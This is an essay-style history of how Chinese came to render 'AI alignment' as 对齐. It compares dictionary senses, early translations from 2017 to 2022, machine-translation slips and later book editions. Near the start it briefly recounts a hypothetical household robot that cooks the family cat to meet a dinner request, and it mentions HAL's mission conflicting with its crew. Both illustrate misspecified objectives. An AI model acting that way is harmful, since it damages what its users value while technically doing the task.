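# How Chinese came to call AI alignment duiqi (对齐)

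## What "alignment" means and which Chinese words could carry it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Value alignment is a narrower term for making a system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. The standard Chinese word for alignment in this sense is 对齐 (duìqí, "line up level with"), and value alignment is 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up"). Chinese speakers used 对齐 for columns of text and rows of figures before anyone applied it to the goals of machines. It acquired this new meaning in competition with several other old words that translators could have picked.

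*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes an imaginary household robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. The robot cooks the cat. It has carried out the request, but nobody told it that the owner would rather keep the cat alive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described the general problem mathematically. When a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k variables to extreme values, since nothing in the objective counts against doing so. If people care about one of those variables, such as whether the cat lives, they may find the solution that scores best on the objective very bad.

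Researchers now use "alignment" for more than values. *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces a call for papers from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The organisers described the aim as making the goals and actions of AI systems agree with human values, but they also put human oversight, robustness against attack, interpretability and governance under the same heading. "Value alignment" and "AI alignment" therefore overlap in English but are not synonyms, and a Chinese writer has the same choice between 价值对齐 and plain 对齐.

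### Where the English phrase came from

The phrase seems to have caught on in late 2014, though the sources do not settle who coined it. Russell (2014) wrote of "the value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment that the website Edge.org dates to 14 November, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits him with the expression. Until then, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spoken of "Friendly AI". In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter at MIRI reported that drafts of the institute's research agenda still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same commenter recalled that Russell had suggested the word to MIRI that year, but another participant asked Russell at a public event and reported that he said he had not coined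 the name. A second online discussion, *[Resolved] Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, points to an earlier use of "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which few researchers cited.

MIRI dropped "value" because its staff did not want readers to equate the whole problem with teaching a machine values. The commenter added that "value alignment" can suggest reconciling two parties that each have their own values. The shorter phrase took some years to become established. The second discussion traces it through a newsletter in April 2018, the opening of a website called the Alignment Forum that July, a renaming on Wikipedia in April 2020 and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020. A Chinese translator in 2017 was therefore dealing with an English expression that was about three years old and that many English-speaking AI researchers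 did not yet use.

The English word had also widened in meaning. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a 1976 paper by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt on "aligning actions", such as apologies and excuses, which people use to bring conduct back into line with what their culture expects. The blog's author considers this the same sense that AI researchers now use, though he found no sign that Yudkowsky took it from the sociologists.

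### The two characters

The first character, 对 (duì), has many meanings. Wenlin's dictionary entry for its traditional form, *對*, includes "answer", "face", "match" and "opponent". It also gives the senses of checking one thing against another, such as handwriting or accounts, and adjusting a thing until it fits a standard. Its examples of the last sense include 对光 (duìguāng, "adjust to the light"), for focusing a camera, and 对弦 (duìxián, "adjust the strings"), for tuning an instrument.

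The second character, 齐 (qí), means "even" or "neat". According to Wiktionary, its old form is a picture of a field of grain, all the same height.

对齐 is a resultative compound. The first character means setting one thing against another, and the second gives the result, that the two are level. Neither character has anything to do with machines, morals or obedience. Speakers can split the compound to say that the result is out of reach, as in 对不齐 (duìbuqí, "cannot get it level"). 对齐 works as both a verb and a noun without changing form, so it can translate both "align" and "alignment". A writer can name the standard with a preposition, as in 与人类价值观对齐 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhíguān duìqí, "line up with human values").

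### What 对齐 meant before

Dictionaries most consistently record the typographic sense of 对齐. Hack Chinese's *对齐* gives "to align" and "to justify" text, with compounds such as 左对齐 (zuǒ duìqí, "left lining-up") for text flush with the left margin. In a 2024 copy of Wiktionary's *對齊* (the traditional form, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), aligning text is the only sense with a definition, and AI does not appear. Interface designers use the word the same way. Ant Design's *对齐*, a guide for people who build web pages, recommends lining up a form's labels at the colon so the eye can run down them, and setting numbers flush right so readers can compare their size.

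Computational linguists gave the word a more abstract use. To build older statistical machine translation systems, researchers took pairs of sentences in two languages and marked which words corresponded. The English term for this, word alignment, became 词语对齐 (cíyǔ duìqí, "word lining-up") in mainland China. *Research of Chinese-English Word Alignment Algorithm Based on Bilingual Dictionary*, by Deng, Liu and Yu, pools several bilingual dictionaries to find more matches and introduces a 对齐窗口 (duìqí chuāngkǒu, "lining-up window") that lets a group of words match another group. An archive at the Chinese Academy of Sciences lists the paper under 2005.

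A firmer date is May 2009, when a Chinese journal published *汉英词语对齐规范* (Hàn-Yīng cíyǔ duìqí guīfàn, "Chinese-English word lining-up standard") by Zhao Hongmei (赵), Liu Qun (刘) and colleagues. The paper set out rules for people marking corresponding Chinese and English words by hand. It separated true alignments from pseudo-alignments, and divided the true ones into strong and weak, so by 2009 对齐 was a working technical term with named subtypes. The paper also measured how reliably annotators applied these distinctions, using kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. For strong, weak and pseudo-alignments, kappa was 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93 within annotators, and 0.96, 0.83 and 0.68 between them.

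The same abstract uses another possible translation of "alignment", 一致性 (yīzhìxìng, "consistency"), for agreement among annotators rather than for the lining up of words.

Usage in Taiwan was less uniform. *Using Co-Occurrence Information to Improve Chinese-English Word Alignment in Translation Test Items*, a 2010 Taiwanese paper by Huang, Chang and colleagues, uses 詞彙對列 (cíhuì duìliè, "vocabulary in facing rows") for the same procedure. So even for an established technical sense of "alignment", not everyone writing in Chinese used 对齐.

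In programming, 内存对齐 (nèicún duìqí, "memory lining-up") means storing data at memory addresses divisible by a fixed number, which lets a processor fetch the data efficiently. There is less dictionary evidence for this sense than for the typographic one, because general computing glossaries tend to translate "alignment" without specifying what is aligned.

对齐 is also office jargon. *The Dilemma of Corporate Jargon*, Yi's report on the speech of Chinese internet companies, explained it as making sure that both parties are working from the same information. The stock phrase is 我们对齐一下 (wǒmen duìqí yíxià, "let us line up a bit"), and a synonym is 拉通 (lātōng, "pull through"). One newcomer in the report, Liu Feifei, received a message that her team wanted to "align the water level" and wondered why her boss cared how full everyone's cups were. The phrase meant sharing and synchronising data. Taiwanese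 engineers may instead leave the verb in English. A 2023 article in the business magazine Manager Today, *來 align 進度、loading 很大⋯⋯* (lái align jìndù, loading hěn dà, "come align progress, the loading is heavy"), gives the example 我們來 align 一下進度 (wǒmen lái align yíxià jìndù, "let us align progress a bit").

Office workers had already extended 对齐 from lining up edges and words to bringing one party's understanding of a task into line with another's. An employee at a Chinese technology company who came across "AI alignment" would have known this sense of the word. Whether that familiarity helped the AI term spread can't be settled from dictionaries.

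### An old word in a new sense

Yi divided jargon into invented words, such as 链路 (liànlù, "chain-path"), and established words with new meanings, such as 对齐. Linguists call the process of giving an existing word a new meaning sense extension. It often happens under foreign influence, when speakers who already use a native word for one meaning of a foreign word start using it for another of the foreign word's meanings. 对齐 already translated "alignment" in the sense of lining up type on a page, and someone then used it for the alignment of machines' goals.

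对齐 was already a Chinese word before anyone used it for AI alignment, so "coinage" in this history means only its first written use in that sense.

That writer had other options. Some of the expressions below turn up as renderings of "alignment" in Chinese texts from 2017 onwards.

| Expression | Literal English | What it ordinarily describes |
|---|---|---|
| 对齐 (duìqí) | line up level with | edges, columns, matching words |
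| 一致 (yīzhì) | consistent, in agreement | opinions, policies, judgements |
| 校准 (jiàozhǔn) | calibrate | instruments, machine parts |
| 对准 (duìzhǔn) | aim squarely at | guns, lenses |
| 归属 (guīshǔ) | belonging | ownership, membership |
| 取向 (qǔxiàng) | orientation | preferences, tendencies |

Dictionaries show that Chinese uses different words for different kinds of alignment. 金山词霸's *align* (Jīnshān Cíbà, "Gold Mountain Word Overlord", a popular online dictionary) uses 对齐 for the rows of a table, but 保持一致 (bǎochí yīzhì, "keep in agreement") for a prime minister who shifts his policies towards a faction's position. Its entry *aligned* uses 对齐 for a shelf level with the top of a cupboard and 对准 for a captain's periscope. The Concised Mandarin Chinese Dictionary's *對準*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Education, illustrates 对准 with target practice, where the shooter must aim before pulling the trigger.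 WordReference's *alignment* uses 校准 for parts of a circuit that are out of position.

A translator who met "aligned with human values" in 2015 and followed this dictionary pattern would have written 一致, because values are more like policies than physical objects such as shelves. 对齐 was more literal but odder to a general reader.

Russell's 2014 essay also shows why translators did not always have to choose a Chinese term for "alignment". He called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" and also named "the value alignment problem". The first phrase describes a property, which a Chinese translator can paraphrase in everyday words as 与人类价值观一致 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhíguān yīzhì, "in agreement with human values"). The second is a label, so the translator needs a fixed equivalent to repeat. A paraphrase with 一致 is good evidence that the idea had reached Chinese readers, but poor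 evidence that 一致 was ever the Chinese name for the field. Signs of a real term are its use in a heading, repeated use in the same form, or the English word in brackets after the Chinese one.

### Conditions for dating a first use

An attestation is a datable text that uses a word in the sense under study. Establishing the sense is the first difficulty with 对齐, because a search for the two characters returns every meaning described above. It can also return passages where the characters don't form a word. Chinese Notes' *对齐 (對齊) duìqí*, an online dictionary entry that counts occurrences in old books, lists hits in the *Book of Han*, a first-century history, and in the *Book of Later Han*. In these the characters probably appear side by side by chance, since in classical prose 對 often means "answer" and 齊 is also the name of the ancient state of Qi. The entry classes 对齐 as modern Chinese.

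In a paper on language technology, 对齐 may refer to matching words between two languages rather than to a system's goals. A text counts as evidence only if it translates "alignment" in the AI sense and the surrounding sentences make that clear.

A printed journal issue, like the one of May 2009, is about the best evidence there is for a date. A folder in an online archive is weaker evidence, because whoever sorted the files may have gone by the date of writing, acceptance or upload. The date at the top of a web page is weaker still. It normally shows when someone first posted the page, and an editor can change the wording years later without updating the date.

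MIRI issued its agenda in 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and later replaced the file with a 2017 rewrite titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Anyone who cited the new file as a 2014 document would date its wording three years too early. MIRI keeps a public list of superseded versions, so a careful reader can catch the mistake. Many Chinese blogs and news sites have no such list, so checking their original wording requires an independent copy from the time, such as a web archive capture.

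Reposts and machine translations also need caution. Chinese websites often copy articles from one another, and a copy may carry the date of the original, the date of copying or neither. Machine translation is riskier because it can put modern Chinese text under an old English date. A 2016 English blog post machine-translated today may well contain 对齐, even if a human translator in 2016 would have used another word. Where nobody can rule out such dating errors, the uncertainty must be stated.

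Recollection does not meet the standard either. In the English case, one participant remembered Russell proposing the word, but Russell reportedly denied having coined it. Memories can still help a researcher decide where to look. People may also say a word, or type it in a private chat, well before it appears on a surviving page, so "earliest" can only mean the earliest use found.

A search for "alignment" on DICT.TW, a Taiwanese dictionary site, brings up the computing dictionary of Taiwan's Ministry of Education, which gives the equivalents 調正 (tiáozhèng, "adjust straight"), 對齊 and, in a separate entry, 對準. The page looks old. Its results include Webster's dictionary of 1913, and its menu of sources lists a database of chemical elements stamped November 2000. But those dates belong to other sources, so they don't show that the ministry had made 對齊 the official translation of "alignment"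 by the early 2000s, well before any AI researcher used it.

The conclusion fails on each count. The ministry's entries give only equivalents, with no definition or example, so they could refer to text on a page or to data in memory, and nothing in them points to AI. They are undated, and the dates nearby belong to other databases. DICT.TW is also a search page that reproduces other people's word lists, so its copy may differ from what the ministry issued. A glossary of network terms on the same page has the same three words in the same order, which suggests that one list drew on the other or both drew on a common source, so it is probably not independent support. A dated printing of the ministry's dictionary would supply the missing year, but the entry would still be evidence only of a general computing term, not of a first use of 对齐 for AI.

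## Early translations of declarations, talks and newsletters, 2017 to 2022

The earliest Chinese translations found mostly follow the dictionaries, usually translating "aligned with human values" with some form of 一致. Translators had difficulty when "alignment" was a name, as in a heading or after words such as "we call this". Of the four texts discussed here, a declaration, a talk, an essay and a newsletter, three use the English word as a name, and each translator gave it a different Chinese form. Only the newsletter translation uses 对齐, and its date is uncertain.

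### "Value belonging" in the Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. The tenth, titled "Value Alignment", is that developers should design highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour will align with human values for as long as the systems operate.

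A bilingual copy of the *Asilomar AI Principles* on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science website has two quite different Chinese expressions for the same English word.

| English | Chinese | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| "Value Alignment" (title of principle 10) | 价值归属 (jiàzhí guīshǔ) | value belonging |
| "align with human values" (text of principle 10) | 与人类的价值观相一致 (yǔ rénlèi de jiàzhíguān xiāng yīzhì) | mutually consistent with humanity's values |
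| "What set of values should AI be aligned with" (principle 2) | 人工智能应该归属于什么样的价值体系 (réngōng zhìnéng yīnggāi guīshǔ yú shénmeyàng de jiàzhí tǐxì) | what kind of value system should AI belong to |
| "compatible with ideals" (principle 11) | 和……理想相一致 (hé … lǐxiǎng xiāng yīzhì) | mutually consistent with ideals |

归属 ordinarily refers to who owns a piece of land or which body an office comes under. Principle 2 uses it to describe AI as belonging to a value system. This changes the principle's meaning, because a machine could belong to a tradition, in the sense that it came out of it, and still pursue goals that people in that tradition would reject.

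The title of principle 10 translates "align" as 归属, while the sentence under it uses 相一致, so someone reading only the Chinese could not tell that both stand for the same English verb. 相一致 was an ordinary phrase for two things being in agreement, not a fixed equivalent of "align", and the translator used it again in principle 11 for "compatible with".

English-speaking researchers were also arguing about the wording. Conn (2017) interviewed several signatories of the principles in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal thought "assured" was too strong, because much of what people value may be innate and out of reach of machine learning, so perfect alignment may be impossible. Toby Walsh wanted to delete "highly", because even a system with little autonomy ought to be aligned.

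Bengio's objection makes sense only if alignment comes in degrees. Chinese speakers readily say 基本一致 (jīběn yīzhì, "basically consistent") or 完全一致 (wánquán yīzhì, "completely consistent"), so a translator could reproduce his point with 一致. His point is hard to reproduce with 归属, because a plot of land, for example, either belongs to someone or doesn't.

The Shanghai copy has no date or translator's name. The English page, Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is dated 11 August 2017, but Conn had already quoted the tenth principle on 3 February, so the August date applies to the web page rather than the document. Both English pages link to a Chinese version. *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019), a reader's summary dated 9 June 2019, also mentions a Chinese translation, so one existed by then.

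A second copy of the Chinese text suggests an earlier date. *人工智能的伦理和价值观* (Réngōng zhìnéng de lúnlǐ hé jiàzhíguān, "The ethics and values of AI"), on the programmers' website CSDN, has an introduction that gives the number of signatories as more than 2,000, including 844 AI and robotics experts. FLI's page now puts the number of such researchers at 1,200. If the figure of 844 was current when the introduction was written, the introduction dates from early in the signature campaign. But people often copy old numbers when they repost articles.

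The two copies must go back to one text, so they are not independent evidence for 价值归属. Both have a stray pair of empty brackets after the word for funding in principle 2, and both misspell 允许 (yǔnxǔ, "allow") as 充许 in principle 13. Two people translating separately would hardly make the same mistakes. The translator is unknown for now, and it would take an archived copy of FLI's Chinese page to establish whether the text was FLI's own Chinese version.

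The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have had other Chinese pages at the time. Its *AI Open Letter Chinese* (2017), a translation of an earlier letter on research priorities, is dated 15 May 2017. The signatories want AI systems to 做我们想要它们做的事情 (zuò wǒmen xiǎng yào tāmen zuò de shìqing, "do the things we want them to do"). This expresses the idea of alignment without a term for it, but the English letter has no term there either, so the passage can't show how FLI's translators would have translated "alignment".

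### A name for the failure in Russell's TED talk

Stuart Russell presented the problem to a general audience in a TED talk in 2017. He told the story of King Midas, who starved after asking for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then said, "In modern terms, we call this 'the value alignment problem.'" A translator can't paraphrase the term here, because Russell is introducing it as a name.

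VoiceTube, a website for people learning English, has the talk with subtitles in Traditional characters, credited to 易帆 余 (Yìfān Yú) as translator and Wilde Luo as reviewer. The problem appears in the subtitles as 價值取向不一致問題 (jiàzhí qǔxiàng bù yīzhì wèntí, "value-orientation inconsistency problem"), with the quotation marks that Chinese writers put around a new term.

The English phrase names a goal, alignment, and describes reaching it as a problem, while the Chinese phrase names the failure to reach it. The Chinese wording suits the passage, since Russell had just described a king who got something other than what he wanted. It works less well outside the talk, for example in the name of a university laboratory, because without 問題 (wèntí, "problem") it refers to what researchers are trying to prevent. The English phrase without "problem" is "value alignment", which is what they are trying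 to achieve.

Elsewhere in the subtitles the wording changes with the sentence:

- For an objective "not, in fact, truly aligned with what we want", the subtitles have 不符合實際需求 (bù fúhé shíjì xūqiú, "does not fit actual needs").
- Where Russell says that a coffee-fetching robot's single-minded pursuit is not aligned with humanity's objectives, they have 並不一致 (bìng bù yīzhì, "not at all consistent").
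- For HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose mission is not aligned with the crew's objectives, they have plain 不一致 (bù yīzhì, "not consistent").

Russell also quoted a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that the purpose put into a machine had better be the one people really want. The quotation does not contain the word "align", but the subtitles describe the match between the two purposes as 相吻合 (xiāng wěnhé, "fit each other"), which could equally have translated "align". The subtitles of this one talk therefore express such a match in several ways. They use 不一致 most consistently, and it became the core of the new name.

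These subtitles may have been converted from a Simplified version. They misspell 複雜 (fùzá, "complicated") as 覆雜. Simplified Chinese has a single character, 复, where Traditional Chinese distinguishes several, and conversion software sometimes picks the wrong one. The subtitles also mix regional vocabulary, with the Taiwanese 人工智慧 (réngōng zhìhuì, "artificial wisdom") for AI but twice the mainland 信息 (xìnxī, "information") where a Taiwanese writer would normally put 資訊 (zīxùn). They could be a mainland draft that someone converted and then adapted for Taiwan, or the work of two people from different places. Even if there was a Simplified draft, we can't tell from these slips which name it used for the problem.

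### Consistency and "carrying values" in an essay and an interview

The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold, then at Cambridge, wrote a short essay on whether safe AI would have to police human morals. The Chinese version is titled *人工智能时代 如何与AI安全共处* (Réngōng zhìnéng shídài, rúhé yǔ AI ānquán gòngchǔ, "In the age of AI, how to live safely with AI"). A copy on Tencent's website for software developers credits the translation to "Snow", working for 牛津剑桥校友会 (Niújīn Jiànqiáo xiàoyǒuhuì, "Oxford and Cambridge alumni association"), an account on the messaging service WeChat. The link to the source contains the figures 20180421, which read as 21 April 2018. This is the best-dated of the four texts, because a date in a link is harder to change later than one printed at the top of a page.

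The essay never needs a name for AI alignment. "Aligned" occurs twice, in phrases about values, and the translator paraphrased it both times with 一致.

The introduction says that powerful AI must be "reliably aligned with human values". The Chinese translation is 与人类价值观相一致才够可靠 (yǔ rénlèi jiàzhíguān xiāng yīzhì cái gòu kěkào, "only reliable enough if consistent with human values"). "Reliably" in the English describes the alignment, which must hold every time. The translation instead describes the AI as reliable only if it is aligned, and omits the requirement that the alignment always hold.

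Further on, goals "reliably aligned with our own values" become goals that 与我们自己的价值观达成一致 (yǔ wǒmen zìjǐ de jiàzhíguān dáchéng yīzhì, "reach agreement with our own values"). Chinese speakers use 达成一致 for people who settle a dispute, so the phrase suggests two parties coming to terms, as a commenter at MIRI thought the English "value alignment" did.

In the next sentence the translator came close to using 对齐. Price and Vold complain that people do poorly by the standards they want machines to aim for. The translator rendered "aim for" as 向……看齐 (xiàng … kànqí, "look towards … and line up"). 看齐, which shares the character 齐 with 对齐, is a drill command for soldiers forming a straight rank, and figuratively it means following somebody's example. So in 2018 a Chinese writer could describe a machine as lining up with a moral standard without explaining the image. But the translator used 看齐 for "aim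 for" and kept 一致 for "aligned".

In another bilingual text, the Chinese is further from the English. *Keeping AI Well Behaved*, an FLI interview with the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, appeared in Chinese on a CSDN blog. It is undated but refers to the end of 2020 as in the future. Parkes studies how to reward the separate AI systems in, say, a self-driving car so that the car as a whole behaves well. In the English, his aim is "a value-aligned AI system". The Chinese has 带有价值观的 (dàiyǒu jiàzhíguān de, "carrying values") in one place and 有价值倾向的 (yǒu jiàzhí qīngxiàng de, "having a value tendency") in another.

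Both Chinese phrases lose the relation that "aligned" expresses, since a system with cruel values also carries values. The translator rendered Parkes's "aligning incentives", an economist's phrase for making each party profit from what is good for the group, as 协调激励 (xiétiáo jīlì, "coordinate incentives"). That works for incentives, but it hides the link with "value-aligned" that English readers can see. The translation also contains careless errors. It changes ten million self-driving cars to one million, and it describes systems that try to maximise their rewards as trying to reduce them.

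### 对齐 in a newsletter of uncertain date

The Alignment Newsletter was written for people already working on AI alignment. According to the EA Forum page *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah founded the weekly digest in 2018, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. It had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022.

A Chinese version of one issue of the Alignment Newsletter survives as an online document. The largest group of summaries has the heading 技术AI对齐 (jìshù AI duìqí, "technical AI lining-up"), and an item near the end of that group comes under 杂项（对齐） (záxiàng (duìqí), "miscellaneous (lining-up)"). Duìqí clearly refers here to AI alignment, not to lining up margins or matching words, because the summaries in this group cover research agendas, learning human intentions, interpretability and robustness. One summary describes training a model of human values from people's answers to questions.

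对齐 meets two of the conditions for a real term here, since it appears in headings and recurs in the same form. But the translation leaves the newsletter's own title in English, along with the first part of AI Alignment播客 (AI Alignment bōkè, "AI Alignment podcast"). 对齐 never appears in the running text, so it is unclear whether the translator would have used it as a verb. 价值对齐 does not appear at all.

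The English original dates from late February or March 2019, probably early in that period. The list of issues in *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) dates issue 1 to 9 April 2018 and the following issues a week apart. At that rate, issue 46 would have come out around 18 February 2019. The Chinese document refers back to issue 46 for GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, and summarises a blog post of 22 February 2019. It also announces a summer programme with an application deadline of 31 March.

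The issue's date, February 2019, is only the earliest possible date for the Chinese translation. A translator could have worked from the issue that same week or three years later, or revised the file since. By about 2022 English-speaking researchers were listing the newsletter among the alignment texts available in Chinese, but this doesn't show what wording the translation had then. If the translation is as old as the issue, it has the earliest use of 对齐 for AI alignment among these texts, since the April 2018 essay and the other early translations don't use the term. A chronology that lists the newsletter under "February 2019" should state that condition.

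### Xiaohu Zhu's translations

The document names no translator. The most likely candidate is Xiaohu Zhu (朱小虎, Zhū Xiǎohǔ), founder or member of a small group, the Center for Safe AGI, though the evidence is indirect. In an online discussion around 2022 about alignment material in Chinese, someone mentioned the newsletter's translations, and Zhu replied that he had now synced them. This suggests that he looked after the translations, but it does not show that he translated this issue in 2019 or that he worked alone.

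Zhu did sign a later translation, of Bostrom and Shulman's *关于数字心灵和社会的命题* (Guānyú shùzì xīnlíng hé shèhuì de mìngtí, "Propositions about digital minds and society"). In it the two Oxford philosophers discuss what people and digital minds might owe each other. The Chinese text is undated, but its bibliography includes a paper from October 2021, so it can't be older than that.

Here 对齐 has become a working word. It occurs five times, in several grammatical roles:

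- 人工智能对齐问题 (réngōng zhìnéng duìqí wèntí, "AI lining-up problem") names the research problem.
- 成功对齐的人工智能 (chénggōng duìqí de réngōng zhìnéng, "successfully lined-up AI") describes a system that meets the standard.
- 未对齐的人工智能 (wèi duìqí de réngōng zhìnéng, "AI not lined up") describes one that doesn't, and variants of the phrase account for the other uses.

But the text isn't consistent. In one passage, powerful AI that is not aligned becomes 未结盟人工智能 (wèi jiéméng réngōng zhìnéng, "AI that has not formed an alliance"). 结盟 is a diplomatic term that Chinese speakers know from 不结盟运动 (bù jiéméng yùndòng), the Non-Aligned Movement of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. Another passage, on agents whose motives match those of the people they work for, uses 高度一致 (gāodù yīzhì, "highly consistent"). Since the text uses three different words, the translator probably wasn't working from a fixed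 list of equivalents.

The Chinese name of Zhu's group, 齐智中心 (Qízhì zhōngxīn, "level-wisdom centre"), contains the 齐 of 对齐 and may well mean "centre for aligned intelligence". But 齐 also means "together" and "complete", so without a statement from whoever chose the name, that reading is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Machine translation as a possible source

The inconsistencies in Zhu's text suggest that 对齐 may originally have come from translation software rather than from anyone's choice. Several of these translations contain errors that software often makes but people seldom do.

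In the newsletter, the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill several people, becomes 手推车问题 (shǒutuīchē wèntí, "handcart problem"). Corrupted data labels become 腐败标签 (fǔbài biāoqiān, "corrupt labels"), which uses the word that describes officials who take bribes. Exploration, in which a learning system tries out new actions, appears in a heading as 勘探 (kāntàn, "prospecting", as for oil). Skimming a text becomes 撇脂 (piēzhī, "skimming off fat").

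The Chinese versions of Price and Vold's essay and the newsletter both mistranslate the "intelligence" in "general intelligence" as 情报 (qíngbào, "intelligence report"), the kind that spies collect. The essay has 一般的情报 (yìbān de qíngbào, "ordinary intelligence reports"), although the translator gives "artificial general intelligence" correctly elsewhere. The essay's translation also reverses one of its arguments. Price and Vold warn that people will be in deep trouble if superintelligent machines do not behave much better than humans, but in the Chinese version people will be in deep trouble if the machines do. Zhu's text contains 陪审团操纵 (péishěntuán cāozòng, "jury manipulation"), evidently from the English "jury-rigging", which is unrelated to juries.

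People most likely corrected machine drafts of these texts, some more thoroughly than others. The essay's credit line calls Snow's work 编译 (biānyì, "edit and translate"), a common Chinese label for a free or abridged translation. In the newsletter, the word "debate" stays in English in several Chinese sentences but is translated in others, which suggests that a person intervened.

Translation software of that period learned its equivalents from large collections of paired sentences. In technical English, "alignment" mostly refers to page layout, memory or matching data, and is usually translated as 对齐. The software would probably use the same word for a three-word heading, which has little context. For a full sentence about human values, similar sentences in the training material would pair "aligned with" with 一致. The same program could well produce 一致 for Price and Vold and 对齐 for the newsletter's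 headings. The contrast between the two texts may therefore reflect only the difference between an English phrase and an English heading, rather than a change in Chinese usage between 2018 and 2019.

The same mechanism would explain the mixture of terms in Zhu's translation. Software might render "aligned" or a related word as 未结盟, 高度一致 or 对齐问题, depending on the context.

However, a Chinese programmer translating "technical AI alignment" by hand would also have thought of 对齐 first, since it was already the established word for alignment in computing. The headings therefore don't show whether software or a person chose the word. Even if software did, an editor had to keep it and other people had to repeat it before it could become the name of a field.

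A recent translation system would probably recognise the trolley problem and use its normal Chinese name, 电车难题 (diànchē nántí, "tram dilemma"). The mistranslation "handcart" therefore suggests older software, which makes a date not long after the English issue slightly more likely. This evidence is too weak to outweigh other reasons to doubt that date.

### Concordia's lectures

Around 2022, the translation of alignment texts passed from scattered volunteers to Concordia Consulting (now Concordia AI), an AI safety organisation with a particular focus on China. Its Chinese name at the time was 安远咨询 (Ānyuǎn zīxún, "safe-and-far consulting"). Concordia organised what it described as the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, and translated a number of alignment texts into Chinese to publicise the series. The speakers were Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian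 Christian and Jacob Steinhardt, all of whom work or write mainly in English.

A lecture series matters more to the history of the word than another single translation would. Its organisers need to use the same expression in the title, every announcement and every accompanying text, which can turn one translator's solution into a habit. However, Concordia described the series in English and did not give the Chinese titles of the lectures or the translated works. The description is good evidence that Chinese audiences were hearing about alignment by then, but it does not show that they heard it called 对齐.

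The specialist audience was probably small. In February 2022, a Concordia analyst said that many Chinese AI safety researchers were focusing on robustness and interpretability rather than on how to specify a system's goals. Researchers in those two fields already had Chinese terms for their work and had less need for a word for alignment.

### Which renderings could serve as a term

Besides naming the field, people need to say that someone aligns a system or that a system is not aligned, and to refer to alignment researchers and alignment problems. The Chinese renderings of "alignment" differ a good deal in how well they allow this.

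| Rendering | Verb | Noun | Negative | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 归属 (guīshǔ, "belonging") | yes, with 于 (yú, "to") | yes | 不归属于 (bù guīshǔ yú, "does not belong to") | 归属问题 (guīshǔ wèntí) means a question of ownership |
| 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent") | only with a second verb, as in 保持一致 (bǎochí yīzhì, "keep consistent") | needs a suffix: 一致性 (yīzhìxìng, "consistency") | 不一致 (bù yīzhì, "not consistent") | 一致性问题 (yīzhìxìng wèntí) means a consistency problem |
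| 價值取向不一致 (jiàzhí qǔxiàng bù yīzhì, "value-orientation inconsistency") | no | yes | negative to begin with | long, and only for the failure |
| 带有价值观的 (dàiyǒu jiàzhíguān de, "carrying values") | no | no | 没有价值观的 (méiyǒu jiàzhíguān de, "without values") | no |
| 对齐 (duìqí, "line up level with") | yes | yes | 未对齐 (wèi duìqí, "not lined up") | 对齐问题 (duìqí wèntí, "lining-up problem") |

归属 has the wrong meaning, because a Chinese reader who sees 归属问题 will think of a dispute over property. Grammar alone doesn't explain the outcome, since 归属 also works as a verb and a noun and can be negated.

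一致, by contrast, expresses the relation accurately, and its negative, 不一致, is the most natural in the table. But it describes a state, so a Chinese speaker can't simply "一致" a machine and has to say "make it consistent" or "keep it consistent". The noun 一致性 already has established uses, including agreement between annotators. 一致 also needs a statement of what the thing is consistent with. "Aligned AI" is clear in English, but 一致的AI (yīzhì de AI, "consistent AI") leaves it unclear whether the AI agrees with people, with other machines or with itself. The phrase "highly consistent" agents in Zhu's translation has the same problem.

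对齐 works grammatically, and its meaning is close enough for anyone who accepts the image of lining up goals like the edges of a text. But it loses the English distinction between "unaligned", for a system that nobody has aligned, and "misaligned", for one whose goals are wrong, since 未对齐 can stand for both. 对齐 was also less natural than 一致 in a sentence about values, and none of the translators from 2017 and 2018 used it there.

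The comparison shows why 对齐 could succeed as a term, but not that anyone picked it for these reasons. No translator of these texts explained the choice, although several explained other words. The Chinese Asilomar text adds 鲁棒性 (lǔbàngxìng, "robustness"), the engineers' word, in brackets after a plainer translation. Yu and Luo's subtitles give the English "Decision Problem" and "Learning System" after the Chinese. Zhu's translation opens with a glossary of eight English words, and for "agent" he notes when to prefer 代理 (dàilǐ, "one who acts for another") and when 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ, "intelligent body"). "Alignment" is not in the glossary. Zhu may have thought that 对齐 needed no comment by then, or he may never have seen it as a choice.

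## Chinese editions of books on AI risk

Printed books are easier to date than the early web translations, because a Chinese book normally has a copyright page with the translator, publisher and year, and the wording of a printed copy stays the same. The earliest translated book found to use 对齐 (duìqí, "line up level with") in the AI sense is 《人机对齐》 (Rénjī duìqí, "Human-machine lining-up"), Tang Lu's 2023 translation of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.

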